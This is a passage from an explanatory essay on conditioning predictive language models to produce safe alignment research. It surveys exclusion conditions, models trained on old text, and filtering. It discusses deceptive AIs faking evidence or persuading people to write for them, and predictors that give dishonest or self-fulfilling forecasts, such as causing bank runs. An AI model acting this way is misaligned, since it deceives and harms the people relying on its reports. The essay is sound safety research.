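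Jermyn soon proposed a more modest version for models that can't predict worlds very different from ours. He worried that a model would give too much weight to its training data. For example, if a user set conditions that should prevent the industrial revolution, the model might still predict aeroplanes later on because they were so common in that data. He therefore allowed only conditions on observations dated after the training data ends, which rules out a ban in the year 2000.

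The simplest proposal under this rule is to predict the AI Alignment Forum five years ahead, with no other condition. People would get five years of research early. If five years seemed too long to be safe, they could choose a shorter period.

Users could also steer the research by conditioning on researchers spending more time on the topics that matter most. Jermyn expected such mild changes to add little risk. A user who doesn't know which topics matter could have the model predict a post, dated five years ahead, titled "What I wish we had worked on 5 years ago". His example was a post by Paul Christiano dated 2027. Readers might disagree with the post, but it could reveal weaknesses in a research plan before anyone spent years on it.

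Jermyn suggested combining all three proposals. Users would sample many possible futures, direct some of them towards particular questions, and use the answers to decide what to try next. People in our world would choose each new question, which would avoid the separate problems that would arise if the simulated researchers consulted the model themselves.

The period has to be short because a deceptive AI could arise during it. If the chance of one arising is 2% each year, given that none has yet, the risk is about 10% over five years, 40% over twenty-five and almost 100% over two thousand. The yearly chance would probably rise as AI improved, making long periods even riskier. Patient Research's ban is meant to prevent this, while the five-year version relies on the period ending before a deceptive AI arises.

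Even without a deceptive AI, an accurate prediction of a future forum might contain less human research than the user expects. Hubinger and colleagues point out that as AI systems write more of the internet, any given article is more likely to be written by an AI.

### Running the model in series

To get more than five years of research, one could put the results into a new prompt as if they existed today and have the model predict another five years. Jermyn rejected this because research that appears overnight is evidence of a powerful AI. The prompt for a third run would contain ten years of sudden progress, which is even less probable.

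Hubinger and colleagues note that the improbability can't grow forever. Eventually the model would infer, correctly, that a predictive model like itself had written the research. Its next prediction could still be unsafe, because the predictor it treats as the most likely author may not be an aligned one.

The user could instead date the research accurately, so that it appears gradually over the next five years rather than overnight, and start the second run where the first one ended. But the second run would then begin five years in the future, so the two runs together would carry the same risk of a deceptive AI as a single ten-year run, although shorter runs can make the computation easier to manage.

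### Running the model in parallel

Hubinger and colleagues suggest splitting a research problem into parts and having the model predict the work on each part in a separate short run. No run depends on another's output, so the condition for each run can stay fairly probable. Users could also have the model predict how future researchers would divide the problem.

How much time this saves depends on how much of the work can happen at once. If a share p of T years of research divides evenly among k runs and the rest has to happen in order, the period each chain of work needs is

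(1 − p) × T + p × T / k

Suppose a solution needs fifty years of research, and 80% of it can be done in parallel. Forty runs would finish the parallel part in one year, but the other ten years of work must still be done in order, so more runs can't bring the total below ten years. Jermyn similarly distinguished broad problems, which many short runs could cover, from deep ones, where each discovery depends on the last. For deep problems, he thought users would need conditions that delay advanced AI.

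Running the model many times can also raise the chance of getting at least one bad sample. If each of 100 runs has an independent 1% risk, that chance is about 63%. If the runs all share the same 1% risk instead, the chance stays at 1%, but if one sample is bad, they all are. The expected number of bad samples among 100 runs is one in either case.

Comparing samples is less useful when their failures are correlated. Hubinger and colleagues mention taking a majority vote among similar runs. If each of five runs has a 1% chance of being bad and the runs are independent, the chance that three or more are bad is about one in 100,000. If the runs are fully correlated, that chance remains 1%, and the agreement between them would falsely reassure the user. Voting also requires answers that can be compared, and it doesn't help if a single bad output can do damage by itself, for example by attacking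 the computer that runs the model.

### The human ceiling

Even a perfect prediction of human research contains only what humans could produce. Hubinger and colleagues call this limit "max human" and define it as what any group of highly capable people could achieve under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. If a prompt requires work beyond what any conceivable human society could do, the model will almost certainly predict that an AI wrote it.

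The ceiling applies to the predicted humans, but the model itself may be capable of more. If it is, conditioning on human authors wouldn't let people safely use the extra ability. Hubinger and colleagues therefore don't expect the method to work for arbitrarily powerful models. They hope the first models able to transform the world will fall below the ceiling, and that people can use them to align the next ones.

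Researchers could discover far more in two thousand years than in five, which is much of the appeal of Patient Research. But the extra time is useful only if the model can work out what they would discover.

A prompt should therefore request no more than the model can do. If a model can write a good paper on one part of alignment but can't solve the whole problem, a prompt for a full solution will get its best attempt at most, while making an AI author more likely. Hubinger and colleagues suggest preparing a list of increasingly improbable conditions, measuring the quality of the output at each one, and stopping when it no longer improves. For example, if quality levels off at a condition with a 1% natural probability, moving to one with 0.1% could multiply the odds of a deceptive AI by ten without improving the output. The procedure itself adds a small risk, because the user has to sample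 from at least one condition beyond that point to find out that quality has levelled off.

A predictor of humans may also fall short of the ceiling. When a model solves a problem in written steps, it does best if each step suits its own strengths, but a predicted human would choose steps that suit people. Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious problem. A user could condition on people with strengths like the model's, but the model might then predict that these "people" are AIs. The user could also describe people planning work for an AI, but their world would then contain an AI.

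### Can a model outperform the people it learned from?

Models trained only on human data sometimes do better than any of the humans who produced it. *Transcendence* (2024) demonstrated this with a network that learned chess from games between players below a chosen rating. The Kempner Institute's summary of the work reports that models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played above those limits, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not.

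The improvement depends on how the program samples. A setting called temperature, T, changes each option's probability pᵢ to

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

At a temperature of 1, the program samples from the model's original prediction. Lower temperatures favour the most probable options. Suppose weak players choose the best move 40% of the time and each of six bad moves 10% of the time. The program then plays the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1, 73% at 0.5 and 98% at 0.25. In effect, it takes a vote among the players, which cancels out their scattered mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the program makes it more often at a low temperature. The researchers found that voting worked in practice only when the data were diverse.

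Low-temperature sampling would favour the most common outputs, so the result would no longer be a fair sample of what someone in the predicted world might write. This should help with routine steps that most competent researchers get right, such as algebra, but it could hurt on open questions, where the correct idea may begin as a minority view.

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three ways for a model to surpass its sources: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. Denoising means cancelling out experts' mistakes, such as those of chess players. Selection means relying on different experts for different subjects, and generalization means combining the experts' knowledge to do something none of them could do alone. Abreu and colleagues studied all three with simulated experts whose knowledge they controlled, and found that several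 kinds of diversity in the training data helped.

None of these results shows a predictor exceeding the human ceiling, which is much higher than any one contributor's ability. The chess models outplayed weak players, but many people could beat the models. Likewise, a model that combined the knowledge of a thousand specialists might surpass each of them without producing anything they couldn't have worked out together.

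## Conditioning on a world without other AI systems

If AI systems write papers like the one in the prompt more often than people do, a good predictor will treat an AI as the more likely author, even though a human team could have written the paper. A user who wants human research therefore has to condition on a world without AI systems, or at least one where they are unlikely to have written that paper.

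### The author of an exceptional result

The inference depends on two ratios:

odds of an AI author = (AI works / human works) × (AI success rate / human success rate)

The first ratio compares how many works of a given kind AI systems and people produce. The second compares how often each group's works are as good as the prompt requires. The chess example shows how much the second ratio can matter. Suppose, with invented figures, that computers play 1% of recorded games in both 1990 and 2022, and that one human game in 10,000 reaches the required standard. If one computer game in a million reached it in 1990, the odds that a game of that standard came from a computer were about 1 to 10,000. If half of all computer games reach it in 2022, the odds are about 50 to 1.

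Hubinger and colleagues expected both ratios to rise for writing, as AI systems wrote more of the internet and got better at it. By 2026, AI systems also write working software and mathematical proofs, so an exceptional program or proof is weaker evidence of a human author than it was when the paper appeared. Researchers now add some AI writing to training data on purpose. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) used several language models to write 14.9 million documents, about 11 billion tokens, for experiments described below. A model that represents its data source accurately will predict that some text has AI authors even where no byline names one.

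Predicting AI writing is dangerous when only an AI much more capable than an ordinary chat assistant could satisfy the prompt, because that AI might be deceptive. Most AI writing, such as an article by a chat assistant, is harmless to predict. A user can reduce the risk by making an AI author less likely, or by making any AI in the predicted world less likely to be deceptive.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that the method achieves nothing if users can't do either. Predictions of the future would then be safe only if deceptive AIs were unlikely to arise anyway, so conditioning would work only in cases where people were already going to be fine. This is slightly too strong, since a prediction can also provide a solution that would otherwise have come too late. But the argument explains why so much of the paper is about ways to remove AI from the predicted world.

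### A report that no AI exists

The obvious approach is to condition the model on news reports saying that nobody has built a powerful AI. Suppose the model assigns 90% probability to a world without one, 9% to a world where everybody knows about one, and 1% to a world where one exists in secret. The reports rule out the second world. The probability of the first then rises to 98.9%, but the third also rises, to 1.1%, because newspapers would print the same reports if the AI were secret. As with the diamond and the screen, the user can condition only on what is reported, not on whether a powerful AI actually exists.

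Users can instead condition on events that would make AI hard to build. Hubinger and colleagues suggest a natural disaster that destroys chip factories, a breakdown in international relations that damages supply chains, a large rise in the price of computing, a collapse of interest in AI, or a catastrophic solar flare. An event is suitable, even if it is undesirable, as long as it would slow AI down and the model doesn't assign it too low a probability.

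Their most extreme suggestion is an all-out nuclear war that sets civilisation back but leaves enough alignment researchers alive to work for a long time. In this scenario, as in the milder disasters, whatever stops other people from building AI also deprives the researchers of AI systems to study, and perhaps of computers, colleagues and salaries. An accurate prediction of the researchers' work might therefore contain good theory but hardly any experiments.

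### Why the strongest condition may not be the safest

An exclusion condition lowers the chance that a deceptive AI arises later, but it can raise the probability that one exists already and faked the evidence. If e is the probability, after the prompt, that a deceptive AI already exists, and r is the chance that one arises during the predicted period if none does, then

total risk = e + (1 − e) × r

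Suppose a user wants ten years of research. Suppose also that the model gives a 1% baseline probability to a deceptive AI existing at the start and, if there isn't one, a 40% chance of one arising within the ten years. With no condition, the total risk is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.4, or about 41%.

The user considers two conditions. Conditioning on the destruction of the chip factories, which has a natural probability of 2%, cuts the 40% to 3%. Conditioning on a ban on exporting chips, which has a natural probability of 20%, cuts it to 25%.

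| Condition | Existing AI always fakes it | Existing AI never fakes it | Always fakes it, baseline of 0.1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41% | 41% | 40% |
| Factories destroyed | 36% | 4% | 8% |
| Export ban | 29% | 26% | 25% |

If a deceptive AI would always fake the condition, conditioning on the export ban is safer, although the ban would delay AI much less than destroying the factories would. By the odds formula given earlier, conditioning on the factories' destruction raises the probability that a deceptive AI already exists from 1% to 34%, while conditioning on the ban raises it to only 5%. If a deceptive AI would never fake either event, that probability stays at 1% and conditioning on the factories' destruction is far safer. The two conditions are equally risky if about two-thirds of deceptive AIs would fake whichever one the user chose.

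With a baseline of 0.1%, the factory condition is better even if the AI always fakes. So the user can't rank the conditions without knowing the probabilities the model assigns to hidden AIs and their possible motives. The export ban has a predictable risk, between 25% and 29% in every column, but that is too high to accept. The factory condition might bring the risk down to 4% or leave it at 36%.

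Shortening the period also reduces r, but asking for the same result in less time makes the condition less probable and can raise e.

### Delaying AI before changing society

Jermyn suggested using a mild condition to gain time for a more ambitious one. The mild condition was a ban on exporting American designs for machine-learning chips. Factories abroad made most of the chips, so he expected a ban to delay production by a few years while new factories were built in the United States. He thought the ban was fairly plausible, given the country's history of protectionism.

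In the second step, society would lose interest in building AI. His example was a religion teaching that only the products of human work have dignity and encouraging people to explore space. The third step would be thousands of years of alignment research.

The delay has to happen before the change in human values in the predicted world, because a deceptive AI might bring about a change that large and convenient. Suppose the change has a 1% chance of happening naturally, and any deceptive AI that existed then would be certain to cause it. If there is a 40% chance that such an AI exists by then, seeing the change raises the probability that one exists to more than 98%. If the delay has cut that chance to one in 10,000, seeing the change raises it only to about 1%. Listing the delay first in the prompt makes no difference by itself, because these probabilities depend on when the events happen.

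An AI that existed before the delay could have faked both events. If the natural probability is 2% for the delay and 1% for the later change, the chance of both occurring naturally is 0.02%. With a baseline of 1% for an existing deceptive AI, the model would assign a probability of about 98% to one existing. To keep that probability at 1%, the baseline would have to be about two in a million.

Jermyn recommended starting with very mild conditions and exploring the possible futures gradually, perhaps a month at a time, to find a likely and entirely human path away from AI. This could help if the search turns up a more probable path than the user would have thought of, but taking small steps doesn't by itself make the whole path more probable.

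### Predicting only the past

The baseline probability of a hidden superintelligence was lower in the past, when fewer people could have built a powerful AI in secret. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider training a model only on old data and asking only about the years between the end of that data and now. For example, a model trained on data up to 2015 could predict an alternative 2020. It would start from the probability a reader in 2015 would have given to a hidden superintelligence, which should be tiny.

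This gives up all the data from later years and rules out conditioning on the future. A developer could instead train on everything and set the prompt in the past, but then the training data would include what really happened. If a prompt reports a nuclear war in 2020 and the training data run to 2022, the model might predict text as if the report were fiction, or as if a deceptive AI had tampered with the record. The experiments on prompted knowledge cutoffs showed that instructions to ignore later events don't reliably remove their influence.

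Even a model with a true cutoff has one piece of evidence about later events, its own existence. If it considers its size, design and the amount of data it has seen, it may infer that somebody built large AI models soon after the cutoff. It might then predict only pasts that lead to its own creation. Hubinger and colleagues find this especially worrying because they want the model to avoid predicting itself.

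### Models trained on old text

When the paper appeared, training a capable model on old data was mostly a thought experiment. Several groups have since done it on a small scale, usually to study history or to test a model's forecasts of events whose outcomes it has not read.

*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which presents a Polish corpus from before 1918 and models trained on it, surveys several of these projects. It describes TiMaGPT as a series of twelve small English models with cutoffs from 2011 to 2022, and ChronoGPT as having a version for each year from 1999 to 2024. Ranke-4B has earlier cutoffs, from 1913 to 1946. It has four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and was trained on 80 billion tokens of text.

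The largest well-documented historical model is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (*Introducing talkie*, 2026) trained it on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (*A Language Model from 1913*, 2026) trained TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens published between 1700 and 1913. They compared both models with two modern ones on standard multiple-choice tests, including ARC, which consists of school science questions, and HellaSwag, in which the model picks the best ending for a description of an everyday event.

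| Model | Text ends | Parameters | ARC, easy | ARC, hard | HellaSwag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.55 billion | 50.8% | 28.2% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% | 65.9% |

Guessing would score about 25%, so TypewriterLM is barely above chance on the hard science questions. Talkie does about as well on HellaSwag as GPT-2 XL, a model from 2019 with less than an eighth as many parameters.

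Some of the gap comes from the tests themselves. When Luo and colleagues removed questions that depended on modern life and rewrote the rest in older English, Talkie scored 52.3% on HellaSwag and Qwen3-4B fell to 54.0%. Levine and colleagues also trained a modern twin of Talkie, with the same design and amount of computation, on text from the web. The twin did better on average, but leaving out anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference. Poor scans explain part of what remains. In their experiments, training on text from conventional scanning software was only 30% as efficient as training on the same text transcribed by people, and simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%.

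These results are a poor guide to what a model with a cutoff of 2015 or 2020 could do, since far more text exists from those years, most of it digital from the start. But the existing models with recent cutoffs are small too. Luo and colleagues report that the model families with yearly cutoffs between 2000 and 2024 used about 100 billion tokens per year and had at most four billion parameters.

With an early enough cutoff, the training data would never mention computers. The model would then presumably assign almost no probability to a hidden superintelligence, but it would also lack any knowledge of alignment. Levine and colleagues tested whether historical models could learn Python from a few examples in the prompt. With a hundred attempts at each problem, all the correct programs were one-line functions or small changes to the examples. In one case, the model turned an encoding function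 into a decoding function by replacing a plus sign with a minus sign. A cutoff around 2020 would keep the early alignment literature and leave out most AI-written text, but the training data would also include a great deal of speculation about deceptive AI.

Historical models may get much better. In April 2026, Levine and colleagues said they were training a model at the level of GPT-3, and estimated that a corpus of more than a trillion historical tokens could support one like the original ChatGPT. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described Talkie, at 13 billion parameters, as one of the largest historical models. A model at the level of GPT-3 or the original ChatGPT would be far less capable than the original proposal requires, because it needs a model that can do new research.

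### How later knowledge gets in

Excluding later text has proved hard even for books more than a century old. Levine and colleagues filtered Talkie's training corpus for anachronisms, but the model could still give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Later text can get past a filter when a document carries the wrong date or an old book has a modern introduction.

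Luo and colleagues tested for such leaks with 1,744 questions about historical events. Talkie's conversational version gave correct information about 53.3% of the events before its cutoff and 0.9% of those after it, and the best-performing version of TypewriterLM scored about 20% and 0.3%. The low figures for later events are only weak evidence of a clean corpus, because these models also fail to recall many events from before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to journals and other serials. The catalogue had dated every volume by the year its series began.

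They also measured the probability each model assigned to short descriptions of events from different decades. For the historical models, this probability began to fall for events from around the cutoff onward, whereas a modern model showed no such drop. The cutoffs therefore did change the models' predictions, even though a few later facts slipped through.

Modern AI can also influence a model through the tools its developers use. Levine and colleagues avoided the most accurate transcription systems, which are AI models, because those systems inserted modern facts into transcriptions of old pages. But to turn Talkie into a conversation partner, they had one Claude model grade its answers and another hold practice conversations with it. They acknowledge that this made its behaviour less true to its period, and an earlier version wrote in listicles after the process.

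Luo and colleagues used a stricter method, taking the answers for their conversational training from documents published before 1913. A program rejected any answer containing a word not in its source, except for a short list of common function words. But a Claude model wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and people then checked them for modern knowledge.

### Removing what AI systems wrote

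Developers could keep recent data but delete everything written by an AI. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that a model trained this way would learn that AI systems exist but that people write all the text it has to predict. If prompted for an exceptional paper, it would then predict what exceptional people would write.

The filter would have to be nearly perfect. If some AI writing got through, "an AI never writes this text" would be false of the training data, and a good predictor would learn something closer to the truth. The leaks in the historical models suggest that such filtering would be hard, since a book's date is usually much easier to establish than whether a person wrote a web page without help.

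Even if the training data were perfectly clean, the model might not learn the intended rule. It might instead learn that AI systems hadn't written much by the time the data ended, and predict that they will write a great deal in 2035. Hubinger and colleagues note that nobody understands well how models come to represent the details of data collection.

They think the most serious flaw is that a deceptive AI could persuade people to write what it wanted. The resulting paper would have a human author and pass any filter for AI writing, but an accurate prediction of it would still carry the AI's influence. So this remedy could protect users from the many ordinary AI systems that write on the internet, but not reliably from a deceptive one.

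### Changing what the model reads about AI

Tice and colleagues tested a different measure, filtering out text *about* AI. They trained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, varying the text about AI in the training data. They trained the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI with a blocklist, which flagged about 9% of the documents in the main stage of training. They trained the other two on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well in high-stakes situations.

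The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and had it choose between two actions in thousands of short scenarios. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The scenarios fell into two groups, and the researchers had invented documents about situations like those in the first group but not the second.

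| Training text | Misaligned choices, first group | Misaligned choices, second group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and the effect carried over to questions without matching documents. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both groups of questions, though, so they may share a style that makes the aligned answer easy to spot.

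The difference persisted after further training. All four models were trained to follow instructions, then tested with a system prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless. The model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Surprisingly, the model trained on text about misaligned AI also chose it less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to train away. Adding good examples only near the end of training achieved most of the benefit. The models trained on good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of ability.

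For conditioning, these results bear on how an AI in the predicted world would behave, not on whether an AI wrote the text. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an AI wrote the text, and a 40% chance that such an AI is deceptive. The risk of a deceptive AI author is then 20%. Cutting the 40% to 10% would lower that risk to 5% without making an AI author any less likely. But nobody knows whether documents about well-behaved assistants would change a much stronger model's predictions about a hidden superintelligence. Tice and colleagues tested small models on questions with two possible answers, and they warn against treating the results as evidence of robust safety.

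Removing discussion of AI might also lower the model's baseline probability of a deceptive AI, though the experiment did not measure this. But alignment research is text about AI, so a model trained without such text would have trouble predicting the next alignment paper. Adding good examples avoids this problem but conflicts with the plan to delete AI-written text, since AI systems wrote the examples.

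### Conditioning on safer AI

Users can also write a prompt meant to make the AIs in the predicted world safer. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on a world where the major AI companies have adopted a method that the user trusts more than the alternatives. They mention whole brain emulation, which would copy a human brain in software, and imitative amplification, which trains an AI to imitate a person who can consult copies of that AI.

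A user who knows a safe way to build AI could use it herself, but Hubinger and colleagues argue that predicting a world that uses it may still help, because that world could have more cooperation between companies, more testing and more openness than ours. The prompt could also include announcements that a technique works, with only a superficial description of it. If the model assigns some probability to the technique working, the announcements should raise that probability. If it assigns none, it will treat the announcements as mistaken or the result of manipulation.

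Each addition also makes the condition less probable. In the earlier example, the export ban carried a risk of about 29% if a deceptive AI would always fake it. Suppose the user adds a report that the companies have adopted a safer method, which halves the chance that a deceptive AI arises, from 25% to 12.5%. If half of the worlds with a ban would also contain this report, the total risk falls to about 21%. If only a tenth of them would, it rises to 42%, which is slightly worse than using no condition.

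Hubinger and colleagues see this mainly as a backstop: if a user tries to exclude AI but fails, it would help if the remaining AIs were of a safer kind. They don't think it can be the main approach until someone has a very good idea of how to align a powerful agent. It also leaves harmless predictors in the world, which cause a separate problem when predictions affect the outcomes being predicted.

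Since every condition so far has a defect, users might have the model predict how human researchers will eventually recommend conditioning it. Humans are more likely to make progress on conditioning than to solve the whole alignment problem, so a human author is more plausible. But the user would still need a safe condition for this prediction. And if the predicted researchers concluded that no safe method exists, the people who had worked for years on the predictor would have lost time they could have used for something else.

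### Conditioning on facts inside the model

All these difficulties come from having to state the condition as an observation. If the model has an internal variable for whether a deceptive AI exists, and a tool could read it accurately, a user could sample many predicted worlds and discard every one that contains such an AI before looking at the text. This would remove even the worlds where the AI is hidden, so the baseline would no longer set a lower limit on the risk.

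An imperfect tool could still do better than any prompt. In the earlier example, the risk with no condition was about 41%. A tool that never rejected a safe world would reduce this to about 0.7% if it caught 99% of the worlds with a deceptive AI, and to about 12% if it caught 80%. The worlds it missed might well be the worst ones, because the tool could turn out to be a "human simulator", as in the vault example, and miss the well-hidden AIs that a human observer would overlook.

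Even perfect knowledge of whether a world contains powerful AI would leave some side effects. If the model predicts that powerful AI is almost inevitable by 2050, a world without any in that year has probably suffered a war or a collapse. The user would be safe from deception but might not get much research. Instead of discarding samples, the user could intervene by setting the variable for powerful AI to "no AI". This could leave the rest of history unchanged, but the model might never have learned to make sensible predictions from that combination.

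Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, can already recover some of what a model represents, as the probes described earlier did. But researchers train such probes on labelled examples, and they have none of worlds secretly run by a superintelligence. A language model also may not represent that possibility as a single variable.

Another approach is to design a predictor whose internal variables have a clear meaning from the start. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a system of this kind called Scientist AI, which would have no goals of its own. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, stating its uncertainty as explicit probabilities.

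Such a system could treat "a newspaper reported that no AI exists" and "no AI exists" as separate statements, with the second as one possible explanation of the first. A user could then condition on the second. This would work only if the system had learned what that statement means in cases where nobody can check it, which is a form of the problem of eliciting latent knowledge. The 2025 proposal set out a research plan but did not report a trained system that could do this. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, that year to develop the approach.

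## Predictions that influence what they predict

Deceptive AI systems in the predicted world are one source of danger. Another is that people act on predictions, which changes what happens. A prediction is self-fulfilling if making it brings about the predicted outcome. For example, if a model predicts that a share price will fall, investors who trust it sell, and the price falls.

When a forecast is a probability, let f(p) be the probability of the event once people have read the forecast p. A fixed point is a forecast that is still correct after people have reacted to it:

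f(p) = p

Some situations have several fixed points, so a model could be accurate in several ways that lead to very different outcomes.

### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes a model's forecast of the chance of a bank run. If the forecast is below 30%, depositors stay calm and a run happens with probability 2%. If it is 30% or higher, they rush to withdraw their money before everyone else does, and a run happens with probability 99%.

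Both 2% and 99% are fixed points. Under the Brier score (squared error), a correct forecast p has an expected error of

p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The expected error is 0.0196 for a forecast of 2% and 0.0099 for one of 99%. A forecaster that minimises its expected error therefore announces 99% and causes the run. If alarmed depositors caused a run only 97% of the time, a forecast of 97% would have an expected error of 0.0291, and the same forecaster would announce 2%. It chooses the forecast that makes the outcome more certain, regardless of the harm to depositors.

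Bank runs can happen even though depositors dislike them, because each depositor is better off withdrawing if the others will. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about falling share prices. They think the incentive to make events predictable is dangerous because highly predictable worlds, such as one where people are dead and so easier to predict, are not usually good.

Predictions of research could also fulfil themselves. If a model predicts next year's posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and researchers publish the predicted posts that convince them, any sufficiently convincing prediction comes true, whether or not its argument is sound. Hubinger and colleagues expect that people would refuse to carry out plans with visibly bad results, but this could lead the model to select predictable futures that only seem good.

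### Three ways to handle the influence

A model that ignores its influence estimates the chance of a run as if nobody will read its forecast. If that chance is 2%, the forecast remains correct after it is published. At a second bank, depositors react more gradually, and the probability of a run is 24% plus 0.4 times the published forecast. If the model estimates 30% without counting its own effect, the real probability after publication is 36%. The forecast is wrong by six percentage points, but the model didn't choose it for its effect.

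A model that takes its influence into account could look for a forecast that stays correct. At the second bank, only a forecast of 40% stays correct. At the first bank, the model could report either 2% or 99%, perhaps depending on which it found first.

A model that chooses among fixed points might pick the one with the lowest expected error, and so cause the run. In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein give the example of a question with fixed points at 80% and 30%. A model that maximises its expected score picks 80%, while one that just reports its honest estimate has no preference between them. They think training may favour honest reporting because it is simpler. Both policies require estimating the probabilities, but maximising the score takes a further calculation that makes no difference during training.

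Hudson and Treutlein are also less worried about predictions that merely look good. A prediction needs to look good enough for people to act on it, and the model may not benefit from making it look better than that.

### Why pre-training leaves the question open

During pre-training, a model predicts text that already exists, so its predictions can't affect that text. A model that ignores its influence and one that would exploit it can make identical predictions on this data, and so have the same training loss. The data also include text in which people reason about how forecasts change events, so a model could learn to reason this way about its own output.

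*Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* is more hopeful, arguing that scoring a model only on existing text penalises it for considering its influence. This is true of a model that wrongly predicts as if it could affect that text, but not of one that correctly identifies when its output has an effect. The post also reports informal tests in which GPT-3 seemed to draw on typical human reactions to its output, without solving for a fixed point. Training only on existing text has drawbacks too, since it rules out learning from human feedback and may make the model worse at predicting a future in which everyone uses it.

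Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, lists four ways a model could come to exploit its influence even if nobody trained it to:

- It might search over possible predictions and choose the one with the best expected score.
- Developers or markets might keep the models that score best, which would favour those that make the world easier to predict.
- A model trained on historical data might generalise this way once it knows it can affect outcomes.
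- Developers might build powerful models by some method other than gradual adjustment of a network's numbers.

### What scoring rules can guarantee

A scoring rule scores a forecast once the outcome is known. It is strictly proper if a forecaster gets the highest expected score only by reporting its true beliefs. Rules based on squared error and on the logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome are both strictly proper, and the logarithmic rule is the standard measure for training language models.

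That guarantee assumes the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases where it does. They distinguished an optimal prediction, which has the best expected score after accounting for its own influence, from a stable one, which has the best expected score given the outcomes it produces. With a strictly proper scoring rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points, the forecasts that match the outcome probabilities they produce.

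In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) asked when the optimal forecast is also honest. They assumed a finite set of outcomes and a forecaster that knows how its forecast affects them. They proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has cases with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better.

The second bank is one such case under squared error. The honest forecast of 40% has an expected error of 0.24. A forecast of 20% lowers the chance of a run to 32%, and its expected error is

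0.32 × 0.8² + 0.68 × 0.2² = 0.232

The forecaster therefore announces 20% while believing the real figure will be 32%. This happens to help the bank, but it misleads readers.

Such cases are not rare exceptions. If people's reactions vary smoothly and come from a suitably spread-out random distribution, Oesterheld and colleagues proved that the optimal forecast is almost never a fixed point. (The theorem excludes forecasts that give some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1.)

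Weak influence limits the dishonesty. Let L be the largest amount by which the real probability can change per unit change in the forecast. With two outcomes, squared error and smooth reactions, the optimal forecast satisfies

|p − f(p)| ≤ L × |p − ½|

For the second bank, L is 0.4 and both sides equal 0.12. If L were 0.1, the forecast could be wrong by at most five percentage points. When L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and it is at most L/(1 − L) × |p − ½| from the optimal forecast. For the second bank, that limit is 20 percentage points.

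With two outcomes and a known limit on L, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as desired. But this rule makes accuracy exponentially more important at some probabilities than at others. Oesterheld and colleagues compare this to paying an expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small if the limit on L is all we know about people's reactions. When influence is weak, the smallest error a rule can guarantee grows at least in proportion to L. A language model chooses among thousands of possible tokens, so the stronger guarantee for two outcomes doesn't apply to it.

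They also ran simulations with squared error and five outcomes. In 948 random cases, the average straight-line distance from the optimal forecast, treated as a list of five probabilities, was 0.100 to the true probabilities and 0.152 to the fixed point. The simulations solved for the optimal forecast directly, so they show how large the incentive could be but don't measure how often trained models follow it.

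A different training objective can remove the incentive. The developer holds the outcomes of the current forecast fixed, finds the best forecast for them, and repeats. At the second bank, a forecast of 30% would become 36%, then 38.4%, and eventually 40%. The starting forecast can determine which fixed point the process reaches. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank example with fixed points at 10%, 60% and 90%, where repeated updates from 50% lead to 10% and updates from 70% lead to 90%. The process doesn't favour a run for being predictable, but it can still end in one. It also requires knowing what each forecast leads to, which nobody can observe for an imaginary century of research.

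### Competing predictors

Since predictions affect events through people's responses, users could request a separate prediction for each possible response. For example, a government could ask for the probability of a bank run if it lends to the bank and the probability if it doesn't. But the predictor could steer the government toward one option by giving a false prediction about the other.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010). Suppose a manager picks whichever of two projects looks more likely to succeed. Project A has a 50% chance of success and project B has 25%. A predictor that reports both honestly has an expected logarithmic score of −0.69, because the manager picks A. If it falsely gives A only a 20% chance, the manager picks B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved that no scoring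 rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this if there is only one predictor and the manager always picks the option that looks best.

Hudson's solution is to use at least two predictors and score each one relative to the others. With two, the score is

own accuracy − the other's accuracy

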